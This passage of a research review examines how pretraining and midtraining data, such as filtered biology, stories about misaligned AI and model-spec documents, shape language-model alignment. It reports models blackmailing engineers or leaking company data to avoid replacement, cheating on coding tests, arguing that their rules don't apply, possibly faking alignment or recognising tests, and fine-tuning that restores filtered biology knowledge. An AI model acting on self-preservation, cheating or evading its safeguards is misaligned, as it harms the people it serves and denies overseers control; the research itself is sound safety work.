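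The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On questions about the biology that had been filtered out, they scored no better than chance when they had to judge each answer separately. When they could compare the options, they did somewhat better, perhaps because some wrong answers are easy to spot without knowing the subject.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted this for the full 10,000 steps, whereas safeguards added in post-training usually fail within a few hundred. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles undid one such safeguard, which scrambles a model's activations on dangerous subjects, but it taught the filtered models nothing about the missing biology. Further training can undo a post-training safeguard because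 the knowledge is still in the weights, but a filtered model never learned it.

By other measures, restoring the knowledge took few resources. The attack ran for about 17 hours on two processors and used less than 0.06% as much text as the model's original training. O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone able to run a hundred steps of fine-tuning could run thousands. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good data, and note that the collection they used, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to produce.

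The filtered models could still answer the biology questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Combining filtering with the activation-scrambling safeguard helped protect against this, but no combination withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.

Removing text from the pretraining data worked well for limiting what models knew, but adding text was more effective for improving their conduct. When O'Brien's team tried to limit knowledge by adding documents containing deliberately false biology, the models' scores on the real questions often went up. Tice's team improved conduct much more by adding good examples than by filtering out text about AI, and the benefit of filtering shrank from 14 points to 6 after post-training. Other researchers have filtered out toxic text, but this did not consistently make their models harder to misuse.

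O'Brien and colleagues suggest an explanation. A precise fact about a virus appears in few documents, so a filter can remove nearly all of them. A tendency such as rudeness or deceit requires no precise information, so a model can pick it up from almost anywhere. Even if it has never read about a lying robot, it can learn deceit from the many documents about people who lie.

### Is pretraining a minor influence?

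Self-fulfilling misalignment is the idea that writing about dangerous AI could help produce it. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* replies to critics who thought the group's own scenario, in which AI systems develop aims their developers never intended, might have this effect. The group wrote it when Claude 4 was current, and argued that pretraining has only a minor influence on a model's values.

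Their main evidence is how assistants behave. Claude's pretraining data included many stories about murderous robots, yet it mostly acts as the helpful assistant it was trained to be. It even seems to share its developer's interest in animal welfare, which is uncommon among both internet writers and fictional robots. Its unintended habits, such as flattery, also look more like results of post-training rewards than imitations of the pretraining data.

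They expect the influence of pretraining to shrink further as developers spend more on training models to complete difficult tasks. Such training could teach a model to value success above its instructions, whatever stories it has read. AI Futures Project cites a forecast that this kind of training would grow from 1–10% of compute to about half by 2026, and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reports that some developers have already reached that share. The group says it knows of no formal argument linking a stage's share of compute to its share of influence on a model's values. Tice's late documents made up less than 0.1% of the training text but had most of the effect, which suggests that the link is weak. This result also undermines the argument that pretraining must dominate because it is the largest stage.

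The group also discusses an experiment in which Anthropic trained Claude on documents describing it as a habitual cheat. Claude then cheated more on a difficult task, but post-training that dealt with its behaviour mostly removed the tendency. In Tice's results, the effect of the documents survived post-training, which hardly dealt with the conduct in the test questions. Both results fit the view that pretraining matters most for behaviour that post-training covers least.

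A commenter on the group's post similarly argued that, in a situation unlike anything in post-training, a model may fall back on imitating characters from its pretraining data. For example, chatbots that encourage users' delusions behave rather like false friends in literature.

OpenAI's results partly count against this reply. Their models had no safety training, so they could easily have fallen back on the documents, but the documents made no consistent difference in chat or agent tests. The exception was the blackmail test, and Anthropic has also blamed pretraining for blackmail. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) recounts that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. Anthropic now thinks this came mainly from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according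 to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026).

Tice and colleagues also care about a model's starting point because a model that begins post-training with bad aims might recognise that it is being trained and pretend to be aligned in order to keep those aims. Starting with a well-behaved model would reduce that risk, even if post-training could eventually bring either model to the same test scores. This remains a conjecture, because the models in their experiment cannot pretend in this way.

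AI Futures Project has a stronger case about what writers should do. It argues that one more story is "a drop in the ocean", and that worried developers can filter their data or add stories about AI that behaves well. Tice's figures support this. About 5.5 billion tokens about badly behaved AI, spread through all of base training, raised misaligned choices by only six points on the matched questions and had no effect on the held-out ones. The large increases came only when developers put such documents at the end of base training, which outside writers can't do.

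## Does a model need examples of bad behaviour in pretraining to learn to avoid it?

If alignment training works mainly through concepts that a model already has, then removing all abusive and deceitful text from its pretraining data could backfire. A model that had never read an insult might have no clear concept of one, which would make it harder to train the model to avoid insults. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reported an early sign of this problem. Models pretrained on heavily filtered text were the least prone to writing toxic text but also the worst at identifying it.

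### How a rare concept becomes entangled

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, suggest how filtering could weaken a concept. A model usually has more features to represent than it has dimensions in its activations, so the features' directions have to overlap. The researchers define the entanglement of feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature:

Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ·vⱼ|,

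where each v is a direction of length 1.

Suppose the directions for insults and for medical terms have a dot product of 0.8. Subtracting 5 units of the insult direction also removes 4 units along the medical one, which may make the model worse at medicine. If the dot product were 0.1, the same subtraction would remove only half a unit. A less entangled concept is therefore easier to suppress without side effects.

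To see whether rare features are more entangled, Li and colleagues trained tiny models on artificial sequences from three sources. The models had to represent 12 features with only four activations per token. With 12 directions in four dimensions, the highest entanglement must be at least about 0.43, and the common features ended up at about 0.8. When one source supplied less of the training data than the others, its features were more entangled, but their entanglement fell towards 0.8 as its share grew.

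### Pretraining on abusive text

The team then pretrained one-billion-parameter Olmo models on about 20 billion tokens of C4, a collection of web pages cleaned of most toxic content. For some models, they added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, so that these made up 5% to 25% of the data. They trained each version twice.

Models pretrained on more 4chan posts classified statements as toxic or harmless more accurately. Linear probes on the attention heads also separated toxic from harmless statements more accurately in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the one trained without any. The average gain was only about one percentage point, but more heads reached high accuracy, and steering depends on those heads.

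The researchers steered each model by shifting the activations of 30 heads away from toxicity. They also tried SFT, DPO and an instruction to be respectful. The table shows how toxic the models' text was on one of two tests, scored from 0 to 100.

| Later correction | No 4chan posts | 10% 4chan posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
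| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The model trained on 4chan data started out more toxic but was less toxic after every correction. With steering, the benefit of including 4chan data was greatest at a 10% share. Larger shares reduced the benefit, but the steered models were still less toxic than the one trained without 4chan data. DPO worked best at 10% or 15%, depending on the test. SFT made little difference at any share, perhaps because it used general instruction data that had little to do with toxicity.

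It is less clear that lower entanglement explains these results, because the team measured entanglement only in the tiny models. A probe's accuracy shows how easily toxic text can be detected, but doesn't measure how far the toxicity direction overlaps with others. Strong steering also raised the 4chan model's loss on ordinary web text from 2.62 to 3.23, compared with 2.60 to 2.88 for the other model. If the 4chan model had lower entanglement, its loss should have risen less. But the same steering strength may shift the two models by different amounts, so it is fairer to compare them at similar levels of toxicity. Weak steering reduced the 4chan model's toxicity to 16.3 with a loss of 2.65, while strong steering left the other model at 19.8 with a loss of 2.88.

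The evidence on deliberate attacks is weaker. With strong steering, computer-optimised prompts succeeded 38.5% of the time against the 4chan model and 46% of the time against the other model. That is a difference of 15 successful attacks on 200 prompts, which could be due to chance.

### Explaining harmful text instead of deleting it

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested alternatives to filtering on models with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web text for harm from 0 to 5, then used a language model to rewrite the milder harmful pages to explain what was wrong with them. For example, a page of lynching postcards became a conversation in which a parent tells a child about racism. The researchers turned the worst pages into dialogues in which someone refuses a harmful request, then turned those dialogues into moral lessons.

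All the models had the same instruction training, including safety examples, and afterwards almost none complied with harmful requests. Differences appeared only after the researchers fine-tuned the models on grade-school mathematics. In the table, each row from the third onwards adds something to the row above.

| Pretraining data | Compliance with harmful requests after mathematics training |
|---|---|
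| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| Plus tagged harmful passages | 8.4% |

The unfiltered model was trained on plenty of harmful text but did only five points better than the model with filtering alone, so exposure to such text didn't help much. The model trained with rewritten text did better than both without being trained on the originals, which suggests that a description of bad behaviour can replace an example of it. The gains from refusals and moral lessons are weaker evidence about whether models need bad examples, because this material also teaches good conduct directly.

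The tags depend more directly on harmful text. Maini and colleagues inserted a tag, which is a special token, at random points in harmful passages, so the model learned to expect it near such text. When the model later wrote a reply, a search procedure repeatedly discarded the half of possible continuations most likely to lead to the tag. The last row therefore reflects a different way of generating text as well as different pretraining. When the researchers introduced the tag only in fine-tuning, compliance was about 30%, so the model apparently needed to learn the association in pretraining for it to last.

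Several of the same researchers later varied when this material entered pretraining. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared introducing it at the start, after 20% or 60% of the tokens, or never. Until it was introduced, the models were trained only on safe text. The base model trained only on safe text throughout was the least safe, which supports Maini's result on filtering.

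Probes separated safe from harmful text best in models that saw the safety material from the start of pretraining. With ordinary text generation, however, the safest base models were those that first saw it 20% or 60% of the way through. Starting early was best only when the search procedure used the tag, so a clear concept of harm may help mainly when a later method uses it directly. Models that started earlier also saw more of the safety material, but safety didn't rise steadily with the amount.

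### Refusing an unfamiliar subject

A model can learn to refuse some kinds of content without having read about them. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) replaced medical words in the pretraining data with a placeholder, then trained a 1.8-billion-parameter model to refuse health questions and answer other requests. On new health questions, it refused about twice as often as a model with unfiltered pretraining, and it refused other requests no more often than before. When they instead removed whole medical documents, the model refused other requests almost as often as health questions.

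Rathi and Radford think this is because the first model only had to detect unfamiliar words. Probes on filtered models could tell medical text from other text nearly as well as probes on an unfiltered model, but they struggled to tell one medical field from another, such as neurology from infectious disease.

As Rathi and Radford point out, this shortcut is unlikely to work for toxicity, because toxic text consists largely of words that also appear in the harmless text a model is trained on. It should work even less well for deception, since a false progress report may use the same words as a true one. A model can also learn bad behaviour without reading about it. If RL rewards cheating on a coding task, the model may learn to cheat without having learned why people object to it.

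A model can know what harmful behaviour is without being more inclined to it. After Orgad and colleagues removed weights that chat models use to write harmful replies, the models could still detect harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. Damaging the models' ability to refuse left their ability to write harmful replies intact. But these models had already learned about harm from their training data, so the result doesn't show that pretraining could teach a model to understand harm without also teaching it to write harmful replies.

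Bad examples in pretraining may also make accidental fine-tuning on bad behaviour more harmful. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used artificial tasks, each with a normal and a "misaligned" version. After fine-tuning on the misaligned version in one domain, models that had seen more misaligned data in pretraining generalised the behaviour more to other domains. On the harder task, the ratio of the change in other domains to the change in the trained domain rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. Familiarity with bad behaviour helps a model recognise it, but could therefore also lead the model to generalise it more widely.

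### Why did stories about misaligned AI sometimes help?

Li's findings, which Tice and colleagues and OpenAI both cite, might explain why models trained on text about badly behaved AI in their experiments sometimes ended up better behaved than models that were not. Tice and colleagues think the early exposure made misconduct easier to target in post-training. OpenAI suggests that it made alignment failures more salient to the model, so that RL could teach good conduct more efficiently.

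A model may need some examples of bad behaviour in pretraining to learn to avoid it. Stories about well-behaved AI often describe the bad option and why the AI rejected it, so they could teach a model what misconduct looks like, as could documents about bad AI. Tice's model with AI text filtered out had little chance to learn this, and post-training left its rate of misaligned choices at 31%. The rate for the model trained throughout on documents about bad AI fell from 51% to 27% under nearly the same instruction.

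Other details of Tice's experiment count against the idea that examples of misconduct help post-training suppress it. Models that read about bad AI only near the end of base training remained worse than the ordinary model after post-training, although they had also read examples of misconduct. They may have read too few to form a clear concept of misconduct, or the recent examples may have strengthened the tendency to misbehave more than the concept. Post-training also hardly covered the conduct in the test, so it isn't obvious how it could have targeted that conduct.

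A model with a clearer concept of a behaviour should also respond more to instructions about it. In Li's experiment, the instruction to be respectful lowered toxicity by 20 points in the 4chan model and 9 points in the other model. In Tice's experiment, telling the assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless lowered misaligned choices by about 6 points in the model trained throughout on text about bad AI and 7 points in the ordinary model. The model trained on text about bad AI had less room to improve, but the two drops were also similar as a proportion of each model's starting rate.

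Part of the anomaly also began before post-training. The misalignment rate of the model trained on documents about bad AI fell substantially during roughly the first 8 billion tokens of midtraining, even though such documents still appeared at the same rate. Tice's team has no explanation for this. Midtraining introduced multiple-choice questions, so the model may partly have been learning the test format. Chance could also have contributed, since there was only one run of each version.

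A serious alternative explanation for OpenAI's result is that the model recognised it was being tested, because many of the documents describe researchers testing AI systems. The largest gains over the model trained without the documents came on a blackmail scenario and a set of artificial moral trade-offs, not on conversations based on real ChatGPT traffic. That fits this explanation, but there was no large gain on other artificial tests. Tice's small models answered without reasoning, so they are much less likely to have behaved well deliberately because they were being tested.

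### How to tell the explanations apart

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by training copies of one base model on different documents, then giving every copy the same alignment training. The table shows the results each explanation predicts, relative to a copy trained on the same amount of unrelated text.

| Added documents | Clearer concept of misconduct | Greater salience of AI conduct | Recognition of tests |
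|---|---|---|---|
| People lying and cheating, with no mention of AI | Better conduct | Little change | Little change |
| AI safety, without examples of misconduct | Little change | Better conduct | Little change |
| Methods for testing AI, without examples of misconduct | Little change | Some improvement | Better conduct only in recognisable tests |

Researchers would also need to measure how separable the concept was before alignment training, and how many training examples each copy needed to behave equally well. If removing the concept's direction during training eliminated the advantage, that would be stronger evidence for the first explanation. Tests drawn from real use would help detect the third.

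O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tested part of this question in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. They trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on 300 million tokens about AI systems that misbehave only in a specially marked context, which the documents described as existing for safety research. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice under prompts containing the marker, and tested it without the marker. It gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model fine-tuned with the same prompts but not trained on the documents. On broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%.

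The marker alone was evidently not enough, so what the model had read about it mattered. Documents about deception or misuse also reduced risky advice, although they weren't mainly about advice. This is good evidence that reading about misconduct can limit the effects of later bad training. It doesn't show whether the documents made the model's concept of misconduct clearer or just more salient, because the comparison model had read neither the examples nor the discussion around them. The documents also described where misconduct belonged, unlike Tice's and OpenAI's documents.

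The benefit also did not carry over reliably to models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters, and prompts resembling the training prompts brought back some misalignment even without the marker. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) similarly found that small amounts of conflicting later data could override what a model had learned from midtraining on good conduct. Any experiment comparing the explanations would therefore need several training runs and more than one model size.

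## Does teaching principles first change what a model learns from examples?

Several principles could usually explain the same examples of good conduct, and the one a model learns affects what it does in situations the examples don't cover. Most of the experiments on pretraining data tested whether documents change a model's conduct directly. Documents might also change it indirectly, by influencing which principle the model learns from later examples. Teachers try something similar with advance organisers, which are short overviews of the ideas behind a lesson.

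### One set of examples, two values

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) built a training method on this idea in *Model Spec Midtraining*. A model spec is a document in which a developer sets out how its models should behave. The method first trains the model to predict the next token in a large, varied set of machine-written texts that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it. This step, called synthetic document training, is meant to teach the model the spec's principles. The model then goes through alignment training on conversations in which an assistant follows the spec, which is meant to teach it to act on those principles.

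In the simplest demonstration, the researchers wrote two specs with the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but different reasons for them. One spec based them on valuing things that are affordable and easy to get, and the other on valuing things associated with American culture. The researchers trained one copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on documents about the first spec and another on documents about the second. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, which expressed only the cheese preferences. Afterwards, the first copy favoured more affordable options in art, transport and fashion, while the second gave more pro-American answers to economic and cultural questions.

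Because the two copies had the same examples, the difference between them must come from the documents. The Bayesian rule used earlier for characters shows how this could work. If A is the value of affordability and B is the pro-American value, then

P(A | examples) / P(B | examples) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(examples | A) / P(examples | B)].

Both values predict a preference for cream cheese equally well, so the last factor is 1. Training on more cheese examples therefore doesn't change the ratio set by the documents.

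But the documents might also have had this effect without the examples. A model that has read thousands of pages in favour of American things may start to favour them anyway. Li and colleagues found that copies trained on the documents and on general instructions, but not on the cheese conversations, showed the intended value less strongly. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* proposes a stricter test. If T is how strongly a model shows the value, the test is whether

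[T(documents and examples) − T(examples only)] − [T(documents only) − T(neither)]

is greater than zero. Suppose documents alone raise T from 30% to 50%, and examples alone leave it at 30%. If a model with both also scores 50%, the result is zero, and the documents have not changed what the examples teach. If it scores 70%, the result is 20 points.

The *Stress-testing* team repeated the cheese experiment on six models, which gave twelve such results. Six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama showed an effect only for the pro-American value (16 points), and Mistral Nemo only for affordability (20 points). The team had to reconstruct some of the data and scoring, and trained each version once, whereas Li and colleagues averaged over four runs. The effect seems real but isn't reliable in models of this size.

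### Agents that might be replaced

Li and colleagues also tried the method on a safety problem. In the test, a model working as a company's email agent learns from the messages that it may be replaced. It can try to prevent this by harmful means, such as leaking company data. The spec explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and why an agent that knows only part of a situation should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were single exchanges with a user, so they looked little like the test.

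The main comparison was with fine-tuning on replies that included written reasoning about the spec, but without the documents. The table shows how often the models acted harmfully. The figures in brackets are from *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, which retested the released models.

| Training | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor examples | 68% (67%) | 54% (51%) |
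| Examples with written reasoning | 48% (48%) | 14% (14%) |
| Documents, then the same examples | 5% (3%) | 7% (11%) |

For Qwen2.5, the documents made a very large difference on both measurements. For Qwen3, their advantage was seven points on the first measurement and about three on the second.

The documents also reduced the number of examples the models needed. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer examples to reach similar results. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer without written reasoning and about 10 times fewer with it. These figures don't count the training data in the documents.

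With the largest number of examples, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents as with them, as long as the examples included reasoning. Both versions then committed almost no harmful acts, so a harder test might still have shown a difference. It is also possible that enough examples with good reasoning teach the same principles as the documents.

Li and colleagues then asked whether the reasons in a spec matter. They compared a spec containing five bare rules with two longer specs, one that explained the values behind the rules and one that divided the rules into detailed subrules. Both longer specs led to fewer harmful acts. The explanations were better than the subrules at preventing one fault, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5, this fault appeared 20% of the time with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations.

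Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found that giving reasons for rules made little difference. They trained a small open model on three versions of a constitution, using documents, examples and RL. The first version gave no reasons for its rules, the second said only that the constitution had assigned them, and the third derived them from American interests. American interests are a strange basis for a rule against causing harm, so the experiment is stronger evidence that arbitrary reasons don't help than that good reasons don't help.

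### When later training disagrees

The Bayesian rule also suggests that the method has a weakness, which is that documents can determine which of two principles a model learns only while the examples fit both. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* tested this with an invented job in which an AI clerk assigns trading runs to ships' crews. Some models trained on documents about clerks who follow a charter for sharing out the work, and others on documents about clerks who always choose the cheapest crew. All of them then trained on 8,192 examples in which both rules gave the same answer.

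In new cases where the rules conflicted, a 110-billion-parameter model followed the charter 90% of the time after training on the charter documents, 37% after unrelated text and 5% after the documents about the cheapest crew. This is clearer evidence than the cheese experiment that documents can affect what a model learns from ambiguous examples.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases where the right answer was the cheapest crew rather than the charter's choice. The model trained on the charter documents now followed the charter only 13% of the time. The cheapest-crew rule now fitted every example, while the charter fitted only 98%. The last factor in the formula was therefore no longer 1, and 164 examples that all favour the same rule can outweigh a strong initial preference. The model could still recite the charter and still said it preferred following rules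 to making a profit, so questioning it would not have revealed the change.

The same thing happened, less sharply, in the email agent test. When 2% of Qwen2.5's examples went against the spec, harmful acts rose from 6% to 31% in the version trained on the documents. The version without documents reached 65%, so the documents still gave some protection. When 20% of the examples went against the spec, the version trained on the documents acted harmfully 67% of the time, as often as the model with neither documents nor examples. The version without documents still acted harmfully more often than that.

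Documents were also a weak substitute for examples. Two of the charter's seven deciding rules never affected the answer in the fine-tuning examples. Even when all the examples followed the charter, the documents raised compliance with those two rules only from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. In a similar experiment with an invented version of Python, models fine-tuned on four of its rules used the other four less often than they had after training on the documents alone, possibly because examples that never show a rule teach a model to ignore it.

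Some of the benefit of teaching principles may come from examples inside the documents. In a 12-billion-parameter model, the charter documents raised charter-following from 22% to 65%. The rate reached only 37% when the documents described the charter without working through a case.

A model's existing beliefs also limit what documents can teach it. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating on coding tests as a useful way to find flaws in them. The model came to approve of such cheating and defended it when challenged. But when the researchers then used RL to teach it to cheat, it became more misaligned in other ways than a model that had learned to cheat without the documents. Putting the same idea in the prompts during RL, as in inoculation prompting, prevented this.

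Documents that linked cheating to particular ethical stances did work. Models trained on them adopted those stances when they later learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association but do not easily override one the model already has, such as the link between cheating and bad character. This would help explain why the cheese experiment worked, since most models presumably don't strongly associate preferring cream cheese to Brie with any particular reason. But the documents about useful cheating also made the model learn to cheat faster and raised its misalignment on one test before any RL, so they may have strengthened the old association rather than merely failing to replace it.

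The old association probably comes from pretraining, though that is untested here. If it does, the result fits the reuse account well, and later documents would work best on questions the model had not already learned to answer in pretraining.

O'Brien and colleagues report a more encouraging result from inoculation midtraining. Their fine-tuning examples combined risky advice with a harmless feature, such as replies in German or Shakespearean English. The midtraining documents made the model less likely to carry the risky advice over to new questions, but it still carried over the style. The documents therefore affected which part of each example the model generalised. Ordinary inoculation prompting did this at least as well without any extra documents.

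### Do the principles have to come first?

None of these results shows that the order matters. The Bayesian formula gives the same answer whether the documents come before or after the examples, because it only multiplies their effects. Real training may differ, since later training can partly overwrite what the model learned earlier. A direct test would give two copies of a model the same documents and examples in opposite orders. Li and colleagues do not report this comparison. In *Stress-testing*, the documents came at different points in general instruction training, but always before the examples of the clerk's job.

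The experiments also differ in when the model trains on the documents. In an online discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one of its authors explained that this normally happens before any chat training. But the researchers ran the email-agent tests on models that had already been through instruction training, because they wanted to know whether the method would help finished products. The cheese experiment therefore shows how the documents can affect a base model, and the email-agent tests show that they can also help after post-training.

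A reader in the same discussion argued for teaching the spec early. If a model learns the spec before it has any concept of itself, it may later conclude that it is the AI the spec describes. A model that already knows what it is might instead see the documents as a description of what its developers want, and pretend to fit it. The author agreed that the usual order avoids this problem, but neither cited an experiment on it.

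Starting early may also have a practical benefit. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes weeks of failed attempts to train Gemini 3 Flash on synthetic documents, often with severe losses of ability. The team thinks it helped to start from a pretrained model, because it had not yet learned the chat skills that the documents could damage. But they changed several things at once and did not test this one separately.

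### Filling gaps in Claude's safety training

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues study the related question of what a model does when its safety training has no examples for a situation. They considered three explanations for why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed people in tests. The safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, training for other abilities might have generalised badly, or the safety training might not have covered situations like those in the tests. They favour the third explanation. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tools, while the tests put the model in charge of an email account.

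They hypothesize that a model in such a gap falls back on expectations from pretraining. Claude would then treat the test as the opening of a dramatic story and act the way AI systems tend to act in such stories. This hypothesis is close to the persona selection model.

To test the idea, researchers changed the name of the AI in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI had a random name than when it was called Claude, though it still misbehaved quite often under its own name. Its safety training was evidently tied at least partly to the name. The test doesn't show whether the behaviour under other names came from pretraining or a later stage.

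In a second experiment, more directly relevant to pretraining, the researchers trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories in which an AI acts according to Claude's constitution, Anthropic's version of a model spec. The stories were not specifically about blackmail. After the same general chat training, this model misbehaved less in the tests than one not trained on the stories. This shows that what a model learns about how AIs behave can affect its own behavior. It doesn't prove that science fiction caused the original problem, because training on these stories could reduce the misbehavior even if something else caused it.

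### Reasons inside the examples

The most obvious way to reduce misconduct was to train Claude on situations like those in the tests. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 conversations in which the assistant had a chance to act unethically and didn't. The average rate of misconduct in tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%.

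They then generated new replies with instructions to think carefully about ethics, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant took the same kind of action in these replies as before, but discussed its values and obligations more often. Misconduct fell to about 3%, and to about 1% when the researchers increased the data from roughly 30 million to 85 million tokens.

A much smaller dataset, of three million tokens, did just as well. In this dataset, the user had the ethical problem and the assistant only gave advice. In one example, a security engineer at a power company asks whether to let automated defences act without human approval. The model trained on this advice also did best in a broader automated check for misaligned behaviour, which suggests it had learned more than how to pass the three tests.

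Claude wrote the advice by drafting each reply and then rewriting it to follow the constitution more closely. Without the rewriting, misconduct was 19%, almost as high as with no training. So the subject of the conversations made little difference by itself, and most of the benefit came from the quality of the replies.

These results show that reasons can help when they are part of the examples, without being taught first. This limits what we can conclude from Li and colleagues' results, because documents might help mainly by providing explanations that ordinary examples leave out, and better examples could provide them too.

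Documents do seem to teach facts about a spec better than questions and answers. When Kutasov and colleagues turned the same material into questions and answers, models remembered less of the constitution and made up more details. The researchers suggest that a model trained on assistant replies containing unfamiliar facts may learn that assistants invent things, whereas it usually learns facts from documents. The gap was smaller on open-ended questions about values.

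The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% after models trained on a large set of documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI. The rate was still falling when the researchers reached about 350 million tokens of documents. Models that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less, but they had usually trained on more documents, so this doesn't show that knowing the constitution reduced blackmail. The models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, so they had not fully adopted the character in the documents.

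Google DeepMind found a similar gap between what models know and how they behave. After training on documents, its early models could list the desired traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. Later versions behaved better on most of the four safety tests, and training on both documents and chat examples often helped more than chat examples alone. Chat examples alone helped on all four tests.

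### Why did Anthropic's gains last when OpenAI's faded?

To see whether the gains would last, Kutasov and colleagues gave several versions of a small Claude model the same RL. The versions trained on constitutional documents behaved better than the others from start to finish. In an experiment that differed in several ways, OpenAI found that the differences between models trained on good and bad stories about AI mostly disappeared on questions that didn't resemble those stories.

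| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Claude's constitution, with stories about well-behaved AI | Various AI systems choosing between a good and a bad action |
| Amount | More than 300 million tokens in the largest set | About 340 million tokens |
| RL after the documents | Aimed at harmlessness | Mathematics, coding and question answering |
| Comparison | No documents | No documents, and documents about badly behaved AI |
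| Main tests | Blackmail and similar traps, questions about the constitution, an automated audit | Questions like those in the documents, chat tests, agent tests |

The amount of text is the least likely explanation. The largest datasets were about the same size, and Anthropic saw an effect with only 14 million tokens of stories. The same amount of text could still have less influence on a model with more pretraining, and neither company gives enough detail to rule this out.

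The choice of comparison explains part of the disagreement. Anthropic compared models that had trained on documents with models that had not. On OpenAI's chat tests, models trained on documents also did as well as or better than models that had not, even after RL. The difference between documents about well-behaved AI and documents about badly behaved AI mostly disappeared. On blackmail, the one scenario both companies tested, even OpenAI's documents about badly behaved AI helped. Anthropic had no model trained on such documents, so its results can't separate the effect of setting a good example from the effect of drawing attention to the subject.

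OpenAI's agent tests are harder to reconcile with Anthropic's results, because the documents made no consistent difference in those tests by either comparison. Differences in the documents' content could explain this. OpenAI's documents did explain why the AI had avoided the other action, but they described many AI systems in situations drawn from safety research. Many of Anthropic's described the character the model would later play, which may have made them easier for the model to apply to itself.

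Later training is probably the most important difference. Anthropic's RL rewarded harmlessness, which the documents also encouraged, so it gave the model further practice in acting on them. OpenAI's RL was unrelated to the documents. Other experiments suggest that unrelated or conflicting training weakens the effect of such documents. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) taught an eight-billion-parameter model to consider animal welfare. It scored 77% after training on documents and 40% after training on questions and answers, but this advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples. The documents contained about five million tokens, so their effect may have been easier to erase than that of Anthropic's much larger set.

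In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, the charter documents also had little influence when RL on the same ambiguous cases replaced the supervised examples. The documents raised charter-following by only about eight points when the models answered without reasoning first. When the models did reason first, they sometimes quoted the charter but still chose the cheapest crew.

RL that directly rewards bad conduct does more damage. When Khursheed and colleagues rewarded their models for breaking the constitution's rules, the models learned to break them. The models' earlier training slowed this in one of two settings but did not prevent it. Before giving harmful answers, the models usually argued that their rules didn't apply, a fault that explanations had reduced in Li's experiment. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards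 encouraged cheating.

But unrelated training does not always erase the effect of documents. Anthropic's documents lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, measured after general chat training that had little to do with the constitution. That chat training was small, and it was supervised rather than long RL for reasoning, so the result doesn't show that the documents' effect would have survived OpenAI's procedure.

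Later training can also produce broad good conduct. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* that RL on realistic scenarios improved a model's conduct across dozens of tests, including in subjects outside the training, and that the gains held up under adversarial pressure. Lasting effects may therefore depend as much on what developers reward later as on what the model reads first.

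To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could train copies of one base model on Anthropic's documents, OpenAI's good documents, OpenAI's bad documents, or unrelated text of the same length. They would then put each copy through both kinds of RL and run both companies' tests on it. If Anthropic's documents kept their effect after RL on mathematics and code, the content of the documents would be the better explanation. If OpenAI's good documents gained a lasting advantage over the bad ones after RL for harmlessness, the later training would be the better explanation.

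## What do experiments on human and animal learning suggest about building on earlier learning?

For more than a century, psychologists have studied how earlier learning affects later learning. They call this effect transfer, and it can be helpful or harmful. People and animals have already learned a great deal before they enter an experiment, and so, in a sense, has a base model before alignment training. Results from psychology and neuroscience may therefore suggest what alignment training can and can't do easily. But the comparison is only useful if it makes testable predictions about models.

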